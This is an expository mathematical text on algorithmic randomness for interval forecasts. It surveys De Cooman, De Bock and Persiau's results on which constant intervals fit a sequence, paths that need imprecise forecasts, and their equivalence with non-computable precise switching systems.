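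The lawful paths form a meagre set. Take one algorithm and any situation s. If the algorithm returns no proper list for s, then no path through s is lawful for this algorithm. If it does return a list, the list rules out some continuation of s, and no path that begins with a long enough stretch of this continuation is lawful for it. Either way, s has an extension that the algorithm's lawful paths avoid, so they form a nowhere dense set. There are only countably many algorithms, so the union of these sets is meagre. Every part of a meagre set is meagre, and it follows that

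*for every constant interval except [0,1], the random paths form a meagre set.*

For [0,1] all paths are random, and the set of all paths is not meagre.

A fair coin produces a lawful path with probability one, yet the set of lawful paths is negligible by the other standard of size. After a thousand tosses, a million 1s in a row are extremely improbable but still possible, and the definition of a nowhere dense set depends only on what is possible. The paths that are typical in this sense are therefore those on which every possible run, however long, eventually occurs, and the only forecast that fits them is [0,1].

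For precise forecasts, the result was known before 2021. De Cooman and De Bock credit it to Muchnik and colleagues and trace a related form to the debate over Dawid's calibration papers, a debate that led Gordon Belot to publish *Failure of calibration is typical* in 2013. They add that the result also holds for every interval forecast except the vacuous one, [0,1]. They conclude that the important distinction is between the vacuous forecast and all others, not between precise forecasts and intervals, and they count this as a reason not to reserve the word "random" for the precise case.

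The theorem supports this only partly. Its proof uses just one property of random paths, that the frequency of 1s stays away from 0 or from 1, and many clearly nonrandom paths share it. The path 0101... belongs to the same meagre set of lawful paths as the outcomes of a fair coin. Because this set is meagre, a forecast such as [0.01, 0.99] still excludes most paths in this sense, so even a very wide interval restricts the path unless it is [0,1].

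## Which constant intervals fit a given sequence, 2017 to 2021

Besides asking which paths are random for a given forecast, such as [0.4, 0.6], De Cooman and De Bock fixed a single path and studied all the constant intervals for which it is random. An interval *fits* a path if the path is random for the forecasting system that gives this interval in every situation.

At most one single probability fits a given path, because the frequency of 1s on a path that is random for p converges to p. Many paths fit no single probability, but every path is random for the interval [0,1]. If an interval fits a path, every wider interval fits too, because widening only takes bets away from Sceptic.

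Any two fitting intervals also overlap, because by the frequency theorem each contains every value to which the running frequency of 1s keeps returning. So if [0.2, 0.4] fits a path, [0.6, 0.8] cannot. The part that all fitting intervals share can be larger than the range of the running frequency. On the block path, for example, every fitting interval must contain [0.4, 0.6], because a selection rule can pick out either kind of block.

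Which intervals fit may depend on the notion of randomness, and a stricter notion can only rule out more of them.

### Splitting one strategy into two

Suppose that I = [0.4, 0.8] and J = [0.2, 0.6] both fit a path. It is not obvious that their overlap K = [0.4, 0.6] also fits, because K is narrower than either I or J and so allows Sceptic more bets.

Against K, she can bet on a 1 with the factors 1.4 after a 1 and 0.4 after a 0. This bet is also allowed against J, which has the same upper end as K, but not against I, where its expected factor under the probability 0.8 is 0.8·1.4 + 0.2·0.4 = 1.2. The opposite bet, with 0.4 after a 1 and 1.4 after a 0, is allowed against K and I, which have the same lower end, but not against J, where its expected factor under 0.2 is again 1.2. A strategy that switches between the two bets is therefore allowed against K but against neither I nor J.

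De Cooman and De Bock's proof in effect gives Sceptic two accounts, each with a starting capital of 1. She makes every bet on a 1 from the J account and every bet on a 0 from the I account, and a bet from one account leaves the other unchanged. Suppose she bets on 1, 0, 0 and 1 in the first four tosses, and the outcomes are 1, 1, 0 and 1. Both bets on 1 win, so the J account holds 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96. The first bet on 0 loses and the second wins, so the I account holds 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.56. If she had made all four bets with a single capital, she would have 1.4 × 0.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96 × 0.56, or about 1.098.

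The capital of the original strategy is always the product of the two accounts. If I and J both fit the path, then along it the I account never exceeds some number B and the J account never exceeds some number C, so the original capital never exceeds B·C. This holds for every strategy that Sceptic may use against K, so K fits the path.

For the general case, let a and b be the factors for a 1 and for a 0 that Sceptic chooses against K in some situation. The two accounts use these factors:

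| Account | After a 1 | After a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| I | min(a, 1) | max(b, 1) |
| J | max(a, 1) | min(b, 1) |

The product of the two accounts grows by the right factor, because min(a, 1)·max(a, 1) = a, and likewise for b. We also need to check that Forecaster offers both bets. If b is at most 1, both factors of the I account are at most 1, and Forecaster always offers a bet that cannot gain. If b is more than 1, then a must be less than 1, since otherwise the expected factor under K would be above 1. The I account then makes the original bet, which is a bet on a 0. Its upper expectation comes from the lower end of the interval, which is 0.4 for both I and K, so the bet is allowed under I as it was under K. The same argument works for the J account, with the upper end 0.6.

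The minima and maxima also avoid a computability problem. If an algorithm can only approximate a number a, it cannot always decide whether a > 1, so it cannot always decide which account a bet belongs to. But it can still approximate min(a, 1) and max(a, 1).

De Cooman and De Bock gave the result for computable randomness in 2017, and their 2021 article covers three notions of randomness. For computable randomness, it is enough to consider strategies with computable factors, which make both accounts computable. For weak Martin-Löf randomness, an algorithm approximates a and b from below. Since min(a, 1) and max(a, 1) never decrease as a increases, the algorithm also approximates the accounts' factors from below.

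Schnorr randomness needs one more step because of its benchmark h(n). Whenever the product of the two accounts is at least h(n), at least one of them holds √h(n) or more, so one of the two must do so infinitely often. Since √h(n) is also a computable growing benchmark, Sceptic succeeds against I or J whenever she succeeds against K.

Applying the result repeatedly extends it to any finite number of fitting intervals. A non-empty collection closed under widening and finite intersection is called a *filter*.

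### Two one-sided questions

The filter property lets us look for the lower and upper ends separately. If Forecaster says [p, 1], Sceptic cannot profit by buying tickets at his selling price of 1, so her only useful bet is to sell him tickets at p. So [p, 1] fits a path exactly when she cannot grow rich on it by betting only on 0s at that price. Likewise, [0, q] fits exactly when she cannot grow rich by betting only on 1s at the price q. Since [p, q] is the overlap of [p, 1] and [0, q], it fits exactly when both do.

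The possible lower ends p run from 0 up to some limit, and the possible upper ends q run from 1 down to another. These two limits, and whether each is included, determine which constant intervals fit the sequence.

### The open case of Martin-Löf randomness

For Martin-Löf randomness, the proof fails at the first step. An algorithm that approximates Sceptic's capital from below may not be able to do the same for the factors by which the capital changes. Without these factors, there is no evident way to divide the bets between two accounts so that an algorithm can approximate each account from below.

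De Cooman and De Bock left open whether the intervals that fit a path in the Martin-Löf sense form a filter. Persiau, De Bock and de Cooman (2021), in *The Smallest Probability Interval a Sequence Is Random for*, still counted a closely related question as open and gave a partial answer for paths that are Martin-Löf random for some computable precise forecasting system. An interval fits such a path if it extends, however slightly, beyond both ends of the part that all fitting intervals share. They call the path "almost" random for that shared part. If I and J fit such a path, then every interval slightly wider than their overlap also fits, but it remains open whether the overlap itself does. The results that De Cooman and colleagues announced in 2023 do not include an answer for all paths, although their article is largely about Martin-Löf randomness.

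By the one-sided argument, a counterexample would be a path on which, at the prices of some interval, Sceptic could grow rich by mixing bets on 0s with bets on 1s, but not by betting on 0s alone or on 1s alone. In both cases, Sceptic may only use strategies whose capital an algorithm can approximate from below.

### Four paths on which half the outcomes are 1s

The frequency of 1s converges to 1/2 on each of the following paths, but the intervals that fit them differ greatly.

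| Path | Intervals that fit |
|---|---|
| random for the constant forecast 1/2 | all that contain 1/2 |
| 010101... | only [0,1] |
| random for forecasts that alternate between 0.3 and 0.7 | all that contain [0.3, 0.7] |
| random for the forecasts 1/2 ± √(8/(n + 33)) | all with 1/2 strictly between their ends |

We assume that any path described in the table as random for some forecasts is Martin-Löf random for them. The right-hand column then holds for all four notions of randomness, so the open question does not affect these examples.

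The first row is the classical case, and the same result holds for any probability p in place of 1/2. Every interval that contains p fits, because an interval that fits still fits when widened. No other interval fits, because the frequency of 1s converges to p.

The second row holds for every computable path with infinitely many 0s and infinitely many 1s. For such a path, the rule "select the places where the path has a 1" is computable and depends only on the number of the place. Among the selected places, 1s have frequency 1, so every fitting interval contains 1. Selecting the places with a 0 instead shows that every fitting interval also contains 0.

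If an algorithm computes a sequence in which 0 and 1 both occur infinitely often, the only constant interval that fits it is [0,1]. Suppose Forecaster says [0.01, 0.99]. Sceptic stakes everything on the outcome that the algorithm gives, and her capital grows by a factor of 1/0.99 per toss, or about 23,000 over 1,000 tosses. If he says [0, 0.99], she cannot gain by betting on 0s, so she bets only on the 1s. An algorithm also computes the binary digits of π, so only [0,1] fits them, however irregular they look. More intervals can fit when one outcome occurs only finitely often. For example, the path 1000... is random for the constant forecast 0 under De Cooman and De Bock's definition, and the intervals that fit it are exactly those that contain 0.

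### Alternating forecasts

The third path comes from a precise forecasting system that gives 0.3 at odd places and 0.7 at even places. Every interval that contains both numbers fits the path, because a forecast that fits still fits when widened. Conversely, every interval that fits contains both numbers, because the frequency of 1s converges to 0.3 at the odd places and to 0.7 at the even places, and a computable rule can select either set of places. De Cooman and De Bock prove this for any two probabilities.

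The smallest interval that fits this path is therefore [0.3, 0.7], although the overall frequency of 1s converges to 1/2. Even a slightly narrower interval fails. If Forecaster announces [0.35, 0.7], Sceptic can multiply her capital at odd places by 6/7 after a 1 and by 14/13 after a 0. This is a bet on a 0, so its upper expectation comes from the lower end of the interval. It equals 0.35·(6/7) + 0.65·(14/13) = 0.3 + 0.7 = 1, so Forecaster offers the bet. Since 70% of the outcomes at odd places are 0s, Sceptic's capital grows by about 0.56% per bet on average. After 10,000 tosses she typically has more than a trillion times her starting capital.

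This is De Cooman and De Bock's first piece of evidence that randomness is "inherently imprecise", because the only constant forecasts for which the path is random are intervals of positive width. They describe the interval as what we accept in exchange for a simpler model. The alternating system is precise but changes from toss to toss, whereas [0.3, 0.7] stays the same but is less precise. They compare this with statistics, where it can be hard to estimate a parameter that keeps changing but easier to learn the range in which it moves.

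Anyone who notices that odd and even places differ can replace the interval with two exact probabilities, one for each. The imprecision in this example may therefore come from requiring a constant forecast, not from the sequence.

### Forecasts that close in on 1/2

In the fourth example, the forecast after n outcomes is

p_n = ½ + (−1)^n·δ_n, with δ_n = √(8/(n + 33)).

The forecasts alternate between values above and below 1/2 and approach it slowly. They are about 0.992 for the first toss, 0.015 for the second, 0.254 for the hundredth, 0.412 for the thousandth and 0.497 for the millionth. The number 33 keeps δ_n below 1/2, so every forecast is strictly between 0 and 1.

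On a random path for this system, the frequency of 1s among the places any computable rule selects follows the average forecast, which tends to 1/2. Frequencies therefore don't distinguish the path from one of fair coin tosses. It meets Church's condition for the probability 1/2, but 1/2 does not fit the path.

Any interval [p, q] with p < 1/2 < q fits the path. For [0.4, 0.6], δ_n is at most 0.1 from n = 767 onwards, so every forecast from toss 768 onwards lies in the interval. Suppose that some strategy T, allowed against [0.4, 0.6], grew without bound on the path. Sceptic could then bet against the path's own forecasts as follows. She places no bets up to toss 767, then cuts her capital to T/α, where α = (5/3)^767, and copies T on that scale. A bet against [0.4, 0.6] can multiply capital by at most 5/3, so T is at most α at that point, and T/α is no more than the capital she started with.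 Although α is about 10^170, it is fixed, so her capital still grows without bound. An algorithm can approximate T/α in whatever way it can approximate T, so this contradicts the randomness of the path for its own forecasts. The same argument works for the other intervals, with a later starting point if the interval is narrower.

It remains to show that an interval fails if 1/2 is one of its ends or lies outside it. The proof adapts Vovk's method for comparing two precise forecasting systems. If the two systems' forecasts along a path stay far enough apart, one can bet against both systems at once so that the product of the two capitals grows without bound, and the path then cannot be random for both. De Cooman and De Bock extended this method to the case in which one of the systems gives intervals.

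### Two opposed bets

For two probabilities α and β, let S = √(αβ) + √((1 − α)(1 − β)), and let a gambler who faces the forecast α use the factors

f(1) = √(β/α)/S after a 1 and f(0) = √((1 − β)/(1 − α))/S after a 0.

This bet is fair under α, because α·√(β/α) = √(αβ) and (1 − α)·√((1 − β)/(1 − α)) = √((1 − α)(1 − β)). These sum to S, so the expected factor is S/S = 1. The bet wins on a 1 if β > α and on a 0 if β < α.

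A second gambler faces β and bets in the direction of α, using the same formula with α and β exchanged. After a 1, the square roots of β/α and α/β cancel, so the product of the two gamblers' factors is 1/S². The square roots also cancel after a 0, so the product of their capitals grows by the factor 1/S² whatever the outcome.

If α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, then S² = 0.9. The first gambler's capital is multiplied by 2/3 after a 1 and by 4/3 after a 0. The second gambler's capital is multiplied by 5/3 after a 1 and by 5/6 after a 0. The first bet is fair when a 1 has probability 0.5, since ½·(2/3) + ½·(4/3) = 1, and the second is fair when a 1 has probability 0.2, since 0.2·(5/3) + 0.8·(5/6) = 1. The product of the two gamblers' factors is 10/9 after either outcome.

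How fast the product grows depends on the distance between α and β. Let

a = α(1 − β) + β(1 − α) and b = 2√(αβ(1 − α)(1 − β)).

Multiplying out gives S² = 1 − (a − b) and a² − b² = (α − β)². De Cooman and De Bock then use the rough bound a + b ≤ 4, so that a − b = (α − β)²/(a + b) is at least (α − β)²/4. Hence

1/S² ≥ 1/(1 − (α − β)²/4).

To apply this to the path, suppose that Forecaster says [1/2, 1] at every toss. After an odd number n of outcomes, the path's own forecast p_n is below 1/2. At these moments the first gambler bets against 1/2 in the direction of p_n, and the second bets against p_n in the direction of 1/2. After an even number of outcomes, neither bets. The distance between the two probabilities is δ_n, and δ_n²/4 = 2/(n + 33), so at each bet the product of the capitals grows by a factor of at least

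1/(1 − 2/(n + 33)) = (n + 33)/(n + 31).

The bets at n = 1, 3, 5 and so on contribute 34/32, 36/34, 38/36 and so on, and each numerator cancels the next denominator. After an even number n of tosses, the product of the two capitals is therefore at least

(n + 32)/32.

The first gambler always bets on a 0, so her factor has its highest expectation over [1/2, 1] at 1/2, where it is exactly 1. Forecaster therefore offers her bets to Sceptic when the interval is [1/2, 1]. The second gambler takes only bets that are fair under the path's own forecasts. Because the path is random for those forecasts, the second gambler's capital never exceeds some number B. The first gambler's capital is therefore at least (n + 32)/(32B) after every even number n of tosses. This bound is computable and grows without limit, so the path is not even Schnorr random for [1/2, 1].

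No interval with a lower end of 1/2 or more fits either, because [1/2, 1] contains every such interval and would fit if any of them did. For intervals with an upper end of 1/2 or less, the gamblers bet after an even number of outcomes instead, when p_n is above 1/2. The product is then at least (n + 31)/31.

The bounds are very cautious. The sum a + b is never above 1, because it is the square of √(α(1 − β)) + √(β(1 − α)), which is at most 1. One can therefore drop the 4, and the product then grows at each bet by a factor of at least (n + 33)/(n + 25). After 1,000 tosses this guarantees a product of about 1.6 million, whereas the bound (n + 32)/32 guarantees only about 32.

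### No smallest interval

The intervals that fit the fourth path are exactly those [p, q] with p < 1/2 < q. For example, [0.4999, 0.5001] fits. The only number in all of them is 1/2, and the constant forecast 1/2 does not fit, so the path has no smallest fitting interval. This does not conflict with the splitting proof, which covers only finitely many intervals at a time. The 2017 paper has a similar example for computable randomness, in which the distance from 1/2 also shrinks roughly like one over the square root of n.

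Suppose instead that the forecast is 1/2 + δ_n after an even number of outcomes and exactly 1/2 after an odd number. Every interval [1/2, q] with q > 1/2 fits, because it contains all but finitely many of these forecasts. But [0, 1/2] does not fit, because Sceptic can still bet on 1s after even numbers of outcomes. The fitting intervals [p, q] are those with p ≤ 1/2 < q.

The slow approach to 1/2 is essential in both examples. Suppose that the distance were 1/(n + 3) instead of δ_n, with the forecasts again alternating above and below 1/2. Let R(s) be the probability of the situation s under these forecasts, divided by its probability 2^(−n) under a fair coin. If the next forecast is at distance d from 1/2, the expected factor by which R changes under that forecast is

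2·(½ + d)² + 2·(½ − d)² = 1 + 4d².

The squares 1/(n + 3)² add up to less than 0.4, so the product of all these expected factors is less than 5. Dividing R by the product of the expected factors so far gives a computable test supermartingale for the path's own forecasts. This supermartingale stays bounded on the path, and therefore so does R.

Take any strategy T that Sceptic may use against the forecast 1/2. Dividing by R converts the prices of a fair coin into the path's own forecasts, so T/R is a strategy that she may use against those forecasts, and it is therefore bounded on the path. T is the product of T/R and R, so it is bounded too. With these faster-shrinking distances, 1/2 itself fits the path, and the fitting intervals are the same as for a fair coin.

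## Can a precise probability replace the interval? 2021 to 2024

Every path described so far that fits only intervals of positive width comes from exact probabilities, such as 0.3 and 0.7 for the alternating path. Perhaps there is always an exact probability that changes from toss to toss, and the interval only summarises it when the forecast has to stay constant.

In 2017, de Cooman and De Bock admitted that their examples did not rule out replacing the interval with a precise probability. They wrote that to make their claim irrefutable, they would have to find paths that are random for some forecasting system narrower than [0,1] but for no computable precise one. They presented such paths in their 2021 article. In the same year, however, they and Persiau proved that a precise system can replace the interval if it does not have to be computable.

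### Paths that need an interval

The width of a forecast is the distance between its two ends, so a precise forecast has width zero. The 2021 theorem of de Cooman and De Bock concerns the largest width that a forecasting system reaches, or comes arbitrarily close to, in any situation:

*For every constant interval [p, q] with p < q, some path is random for [p, q] but for no computable forecasting system whose largest width is smaller than q − p.*

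For [0.3, 0.7], the theorem provides a path that is random for this interval but not for any computable precise system, even if the system's forecasts vary with time and earlier outcomes. The path is also not random for computable systems that are only modestly imprecise, such as one whose intervals are never wider than 0.39. The result holds for all four notions of randomness, because the path can be random for [0.3, 0.7] in the strictest sense, Martin-Löf's, without being even Schnorr random for the narrower systems.

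The same constant forecasts fit such a path and the alternating one, namely the intervals that contain [0.3, 0.7]. If an interval narrower than 0.4 fitted the new path, it would lie inside a slightly wider interval with rational ends that is still narrower than 0.4. That wider interval would also fit, but it is a computable forecasting system, so the theorem excludes it. Every fitting interval is therefore at least 0.4 wide. Its overlap with [0.3, 0.7] also fits, so the overlap must be 0.4 wide too, which is possible only if the fitting interval contains all of [0.3, 0.7]. The paths still differ, because a two-line program describes the alternating path better than the interval does, while no program gives a precise description of the new path.

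### Avoiding every computable system

Vovk supplied the essential idea and sketched a first proof based on almost sure convergence. De Cooman and De Bock turned it into a more explicit construction, which also covers irrational or zero forecasts and computable systems that give narrow intervals.

The proof constructs a precise forecasting system ψ whose forecasts all lie in [p, q]. Any path that is random for ψ is then random for [p, q], because widening a forecast preserves randomness. The rest of the proof ensures that such a path is not random for any of the computable systems that the theorem excludes.

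There are only countably many computable forecasting systems, so one can list them as φ₀, φ₁, φ₂ and so on. At each toss, ψ gives a forecast far from that of one system on the list. Randomness depends on the long run, so each system must be chosen infinitely often. De Cooman and De Bock suggest writing the number of the toss in binary and choosing φₘ when it ends in exactly m zeros. Then φ₀ is chosen at tosses 1, 3, 5 and so on, φ₁ at tosses 2, 6, 10 and so on, and φ₂ at tosses 4, 12, 20 and so on. In general, φₘ is chosen once every 2^(m+1) tosses.

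Take the interval [0.3, 0.7], and suppose it is the turn of a system φ whose intervals are always narrower than 0.2. In situation s, ψ should forecast 0.7 if φ's forecast lies well below 0.7, and 0.3 otherwise. No algorithm can always decide whether a computable number is at most 0.6, but an algorithm can always find a fraction u that is within 0.05 of the upper end of φ(s). The rule therefore uses u:

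- If u ≤ 0.6, then ψ(s) = 0.7. The upper end of φ(s) is below 0.65 in this case.
- If u > 0.6, then ψ(s) = 0.3. The upper end of φ(s) is above 0.55, and since φ(s) is narrower than 0.2, its lower end is above 0.35.

Every point of φ(s) is therefore more than 0.05 away from ψ(s), and we can tell from u whether φ(s) lies above or below ψ(s). For instance, if φ(s) is [0.45, 0.6], the algorithm may return 0.58, which makes ψ(s) 0.7, or 0.62, which makes ψ(s) 0.3. In both cases, the gap between φ(s) and ψ(s) is at least 0.1.

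Wider systems need a smaller gap. In the general proof, the gap ε must satisfy

(largest width of φ) + 6ε < q − p.

The general proof uses 6ε, where this example needs only 4ε, because de Cooman and De Bock replace p and q by nearby rational numbers strictly inside the interval. The proof then also works when p or q is irrational, or when p = 0 or q = 1. If φ's largest width is 0.39, the gap has to be smaller than 0.0017. If the largest width is 0.4 or more, there may be no gap, since [0.3, 0.7] is a computable system and contains every forecast that ψ could give. On the turns of such systems, ψ forecasts q.

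### Betting on the gap

To get rich against φ, Sceptic relies on the pair of opposed bets used earlier to show why 1/2 does not fit the path whose forecasts approach 1/2. Sceptic plays against φ and a partner plays against ψ, both betting only on the tosses at which ψ targets φ.

Suppose that ψ forecasts 0.7, so that the upper end of φ's forecast is below 0.65. Sceptic makes the bet on a 1 that is fair at 0.65 and leans towards 0.7. Her partner makes the bet on a 0 that is fair at 0.7 and leans towards 0.65. Their capitals change by these factors:

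| Player | After a 1 | After a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic, against φ | 1.0392 | 0.9271 |
| Partner, against ψ | 0.9650 | 1.0817 |
| Product | 1.0029 | 1.0029 |

Sceptic may make her bet because tickets on a 1 cost less than 0.65 under φ, and her partner may make the other bet because ψ forecasts exactly 0.7. When ψ forecasts 0.3, they use 0.35 and 0.3 instead of 0.65 and 0.7, and the same factors apply with 1s and 0s exchanged.

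The product of the two capitals therefore grows at every targeted toss, whatever the outcome. De Cooman and De Bock use the general bound 1/(1 − ε²/4), which for a gap of 0.05 guarantees a factor of at least 1.000625. The partner's strategy is computable and respects ψ's prices, and the path is random for ψ, so her capital never exceeds some number B. After k targeted tosses Sceptic must then have at least

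1.000625^k / B.

The schedule fixes how many of the first n tosses target φ, so this is a computable benchmark that grows without limit. The path is not Schnorr random for φ. The same holds for every other sufficiently narrow system on the list, each with its own gap and B.

The bound guarantees a product of 1,000 after about 11,050 targeted tosses, but the exact factor reaches it after about 2,420. Those 2,420 tosses take about 4,800 tosses of the path for φ₀ and about 2.5 million for φ₉, which has a turn only once in 1,024 tosses. For systems far down the list, the wait is longer than any record people could keep. The definition of randomness allows this because it depends only on whether Sceptic's capital stays bounded over the whole path.

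No algorithm can compute ψ. If one could, ψ would itself be on the list, and its forecasts would have to lie at a distance from themselves, which is impossible. The construction requires deciding which programs compute a forecasting system and how wide that system's intervals get, and no algorithm can do this in general. The players' strategies are still computable, because each pair deals with a single system φ and needs only φ's program, the schedule and a few fractions.

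### How rare such paths are

By the existence theorem, almost every path is random for the system that generates it. If that system is precise and computable, then with probability one the path is not among those that are random for no computable precise system. We should therefore not expect to observe one of those paths if nature's chances are precise and computable.

Under ψ, by contrast, almost every path is of this kind. Both ψ and the constant forecast 1/2 are compatible with [0.3, 0.7], so under this interval the set of these paths has upper probability 1 and lower probability 0. A Forecaster who gives [0.3, 0.7] at every toss therefore has no opinion on whether the path will be of this kind.

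No finite record can settle the matter, because a program that stores the record is a computable precise system that forecasts each of its outcomes with certainty. The theorem is about infinite paths and what every program eventually gets wrong on them.

The construction also limits what the theorem shows. De Cooman and De Bock's path is random for ψ, which is precise, so the path does have exact probabilities, although no algorithm can compute them.

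### Forecasts from a hidden coin

This raised the question of whether non-computable precise systems can do everything that intervals do. In *A Remarkable Equivalence between Non-Stationary Precise and Stationary Imprecise Uncertainty Models*, Persiau, De Bock and de Cooman (2021) answered it for computable randomness and intervals with rational endpoints. Let p < q be rational numbers, and let h be a path that is computably random for the forecast 1/2. They define a precise system that forecasts p for toss n if the n-th outcome in h is 0, and q if it is 1. It is as if Forecaster flipped a fair coin before each toss to choose between p and q, with flips that don't depend on the outcomes he is forecasting.

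*A path is computably random for this switching system exactly when it is computably random for [p, q].*

The fair coin is the simplest choice, but the theorem holds whenever h is computably random for some constant interval that excludes both 0 and 1.

One direction holds because [p, q] contains both forecasts and widening a forecast preserves randomness. For the other direction, let p = 0.3 and q = 0.7, and consider any computable strategy for Sceptic against the switching system. We can assume that her capital is always rational, because this does not change which paths are random.

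Some of her bets may be better than the interval allows. For example, Forecaster offers a bet on a 1 at a price below 0.7 only when he says 0.3. If she makes such a bet in any situation of length n, then h must have a 0 at place n + 1, because the forecast is the same in all situations of that length. An algorithm can check all 2^n situations of length n for such a bet and select place n + 1 if it finds one. This gives a selection rule for h that selects only 0s. If it selected infinitely many places, the frequency of 1s among them would be 0, which is impossible on a path that is random for 1/2. So her strategy contains such bets at only finitely many lengths. The same reasoning applies to bets on a 0 at a price below 0.7, which Forecaster offers only when he says 0.7, because they would select only 1s from h.

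From some toss onwards, then, Sceptic makes only bets that Forecaster offers both at 0.3 and at 0.7, and these are exactly the bets available against [0.3, 0.7]. Only finitely many situations occur up to that toss, so her winnings by then are bounded. If the path is random for the interval, her capital stays bounded. This holds for each of her strategies, so the path is random for the switching system.

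In short, Sceptic could profit from the changing forecasts only if her algorithm could predict the coin flips, and it cannot.

### Forecasts that Sceptic cannot see

The proof depends on the fact that, by definition, Sceptic's algorithm receives no information about Forecaster's prices. This matters little when the prices are computable, because the algorithm can work them out, but it cannot do so when they come from a hidden coin. Researchers who study non-computable probability measures call this type of randomness blind, or Hippocratic, because the tests have no access to the measure.

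An example shows how much this restricts Sceptic. Suppose a coin comes up 1 with probability 0.3, independently of h. The resulting path is almost surely random for the constant forecast 0.3, so it is also random for [0.3, 0.7] and therefore for the switching system. But that system forecasts 0.7 on half of the tosses. A gambler who heard each forecast before betting would wait for those tosses and bet on a 0, and she could multiply her capital by 7/3 after a 0 and by 3/7 after a 1. In 100 tosses she would get about 50 such chances and win about 35 of them, multiplying her capital by (7/3)^20, or about 23 million. Sceptic does not know which tosses these are. She may make only bets that Forecaster offers at both prices, so she always pays 0.7 for a ticket on a 0, and that ticket wins 70% of the time.

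The frequencies do not match the forecasts either, since the average forecast tends to 0.5 while the frequency of 1s tends to 0.3. The frequency theorem for varying forecasts therefore fails without some assumption like computability.

When p = 0 and q = 1, the switching system forecasts either a certain 0 or a certain 1 before each toss. Yet it has the same random paths as the vacuous interval [0,1], so every path is random for it. This includes the path that differs from h at every position, on which every forecast is wrong.

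For any single path, a precise system is easier to find. Persiau and colleagues point out that every path is random for the system that forecasts each of its outcomes correctly and with certainty, because Sceptic's capital can never rise on the path against that system. This is the switching system with the forecasts 0 and 1, built from the path itself instead of h. If the path is computably random for [0.3, 0.7], then every path is computably random for this system, so, like the vacuous interval, it rules out no paths. By contrast, the switching system with the forecasts 0.3 and 0.7 has the same computably random paths as [0.3, 0.7].

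The switching system and ψ are both precise, non-computable and compatible with [0.3, 0.7], but only ψ could be used to prove the 2021 theorem. Suppose h comes from fair coin flips and the outcomes then follow the switching system's probabilities. Each outcome is a 1 with probability ½·0.3 + ½·0.7 = ½, independently of the others, so the path is almost surely random for the computable forecast 1/2. The switching system's typical paths therefore do not need an interval. The proof needed a system built to avoid every computable precise forecasting system, as ψ is. But ψ has far fewer random paths than the interval, and none of them is a path of fair coin tosses.

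### Which intervals have a precise counterpart

The 2022 journal article *On the (dis)similarities between stationary imprecise and non-stationary precise uncertainty models* removed the restriction to fractions and to computable randomness. For every constant interval of positive width and each of the four notions of randomness, a switching system has exactly the same random paths as the interval. The same hidden path h works for all four notions.

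This requires a stronger condition on h. For each strategy that Sceptic may run and each end r of the interval, the proof uses the rule "select place n + 1 if the strategy makes a bet with a positive expected gain under r in some situation of length n". When an algorithm can approximate Sceptic's capital only from below, it cannot in general decide whether an expected gain is positive, so it cannot carry out the rule. The proof still works because there are countably many strategies, hence countably many rules, and Wald's argument from the 1930s provides a path whose frequencies none of them can shift. The condition is much weaker in the original case of rational ends and computable or Schnorr randomness, where h needs stable frequencies only under computable rules that depend on the number of the place. Even Ville's path, with its surplus of 1s, satisfies it.

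No such system can be constant or computable. If it were computable, the 2021 theorem would exclude it, because some path would be random for the interval but not for the system. If it always forecast the same number r, a narrow interval around r with rational endpoints would be a computable system for which all the same paths are random, and the theorem also excludes that.

A consequence is that

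*a path is random for [p, q] exactly when it is random for at least one compatible precise forecasting system.*

In 2022 Persiau, De Bock and de Cooman left open whether their proof extends to intervals that vary from situation to situation. Persiau's thesis, defended at Ghent in December 2024, gives the general result that a path is random for an imprecise forecasting system exactly when it is random for some precise system compatible with it. This version covers any finite number of outcomes, with credal sets in place of intervals.

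For two outcomes, the earlier argument works with a small change. In situation s, the next outcome in h now decides between the lower and upper ends of the interval φ(s), and the selection rules compare Sceptic's bets with these two ends instead of p and q. The rules now depend on φ, but there are still only countably many of them, so a suitable h exists. If one of Sceptic's strategies is allowed against the switching system, its bets are again allowed against φ at all but finitely many lengths, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

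### The interval as a set of candidates

Persiau calls this a *sensitivity analysis* interpretation. A statistician who believes that one precise model is correct, but does not know which, can run her analysis with every model she considers possible and report the range of results. Under this interpretation, [0.3, 0.7] is a set of candidates for the true probability, and a path is random for the interval if at least one candidate accounts for it. Under the betting interpretation, the interval is a pair of prices, and there need not be a true probability. The theorem shows that both interpretations give the same random paths.

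The candidates must include systems whose forecasts change. A statistician who takes "the probability is somewhere in [0.3, 0.7]" to mean that every toss uses the same coin, with a fixed but unknown bias, considers only constant forecasts. None of these accounts for the alternating path, which is random for the interval. The candidates must also include systems that no algorithm can compute, because no computable system accounts for the paths in the 2021 theorem.

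The result gives critics a reply to Terrence Fine's view that some sources have no exact probability. Whenever someone presents a path that is random for an interval, a critic can say that it is also random for some exact probabilities inside that interval, and no fact about randomness in this sense will refute the critic. But those exact probabilities may come from a hidden coin. If they do, the critic's 0.7 for a particular toss gives no more guidance than the interval did, and the coin with bias 0.3 shows that taking the 0.7 at face value can be ruinous.

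Persiau also found that, for computable forecasting systems, Levin's uniform randomness, which tests a path against a whole class of probability measures, leads to the same reading of the interval as a set of candidate probabilities.

The equivalence may not hold when randomness is defined by frequencies alone. Church randomness for a varying precise system requires the frequencies in selected subsequences to follow the average forecasts. The coin with bias 0.3 produces a path that is Church random for [0.3, 0.7] but not for the switching system, whose forecasts average 0.5. The 2022 article suggests that any precise system with the same Church-random paths as an interval would probably need forecasts that depend on earlier outcomes, not only on the number of the toss. Preliminary work also suggested that some paths are Church random for an interval but for no more precise computable system.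 The article leaves open whether such paths exist for weak Church randomness.

### Is randomness "inherently imprecise"?

Before the 2021 article appeared, several people who did not object to intervals as such advised de Cooman and De Bock to tone down its title, *Randomness is inherently imprecise*, to something like "Some aspects of randomness cannot be adequately dealt with using precise forecasts only". De Cooman and De Bock called their title "rather provocative" but kept it, explaining in the conclusion that they were convinced it is true.

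Their case was partly practical, since a constant interval can be a useful simplification of probabilities that keep changing. They gave more weight to the theorem, which they took to show that imprecision has a fundamental role that does not come from oversimplifying.

De Cooman and De Bock also argued from the meaning of "random". Early definitions relied on converging frequencies, which are harder to guarantee with intervals. Since Ville, Schnorr and Levin, however, a path has counted as random for a forecasting system when no permitted strategy can exploit the forecasts, and this does not require the forecasts to be exact. Because widening the forecasts weakens the restrictions on random paths only gradually, de Cooman and De Bock held that randomness under interval forecasts differs from randomness under precise ones in degree, while others thought it differed in kind.

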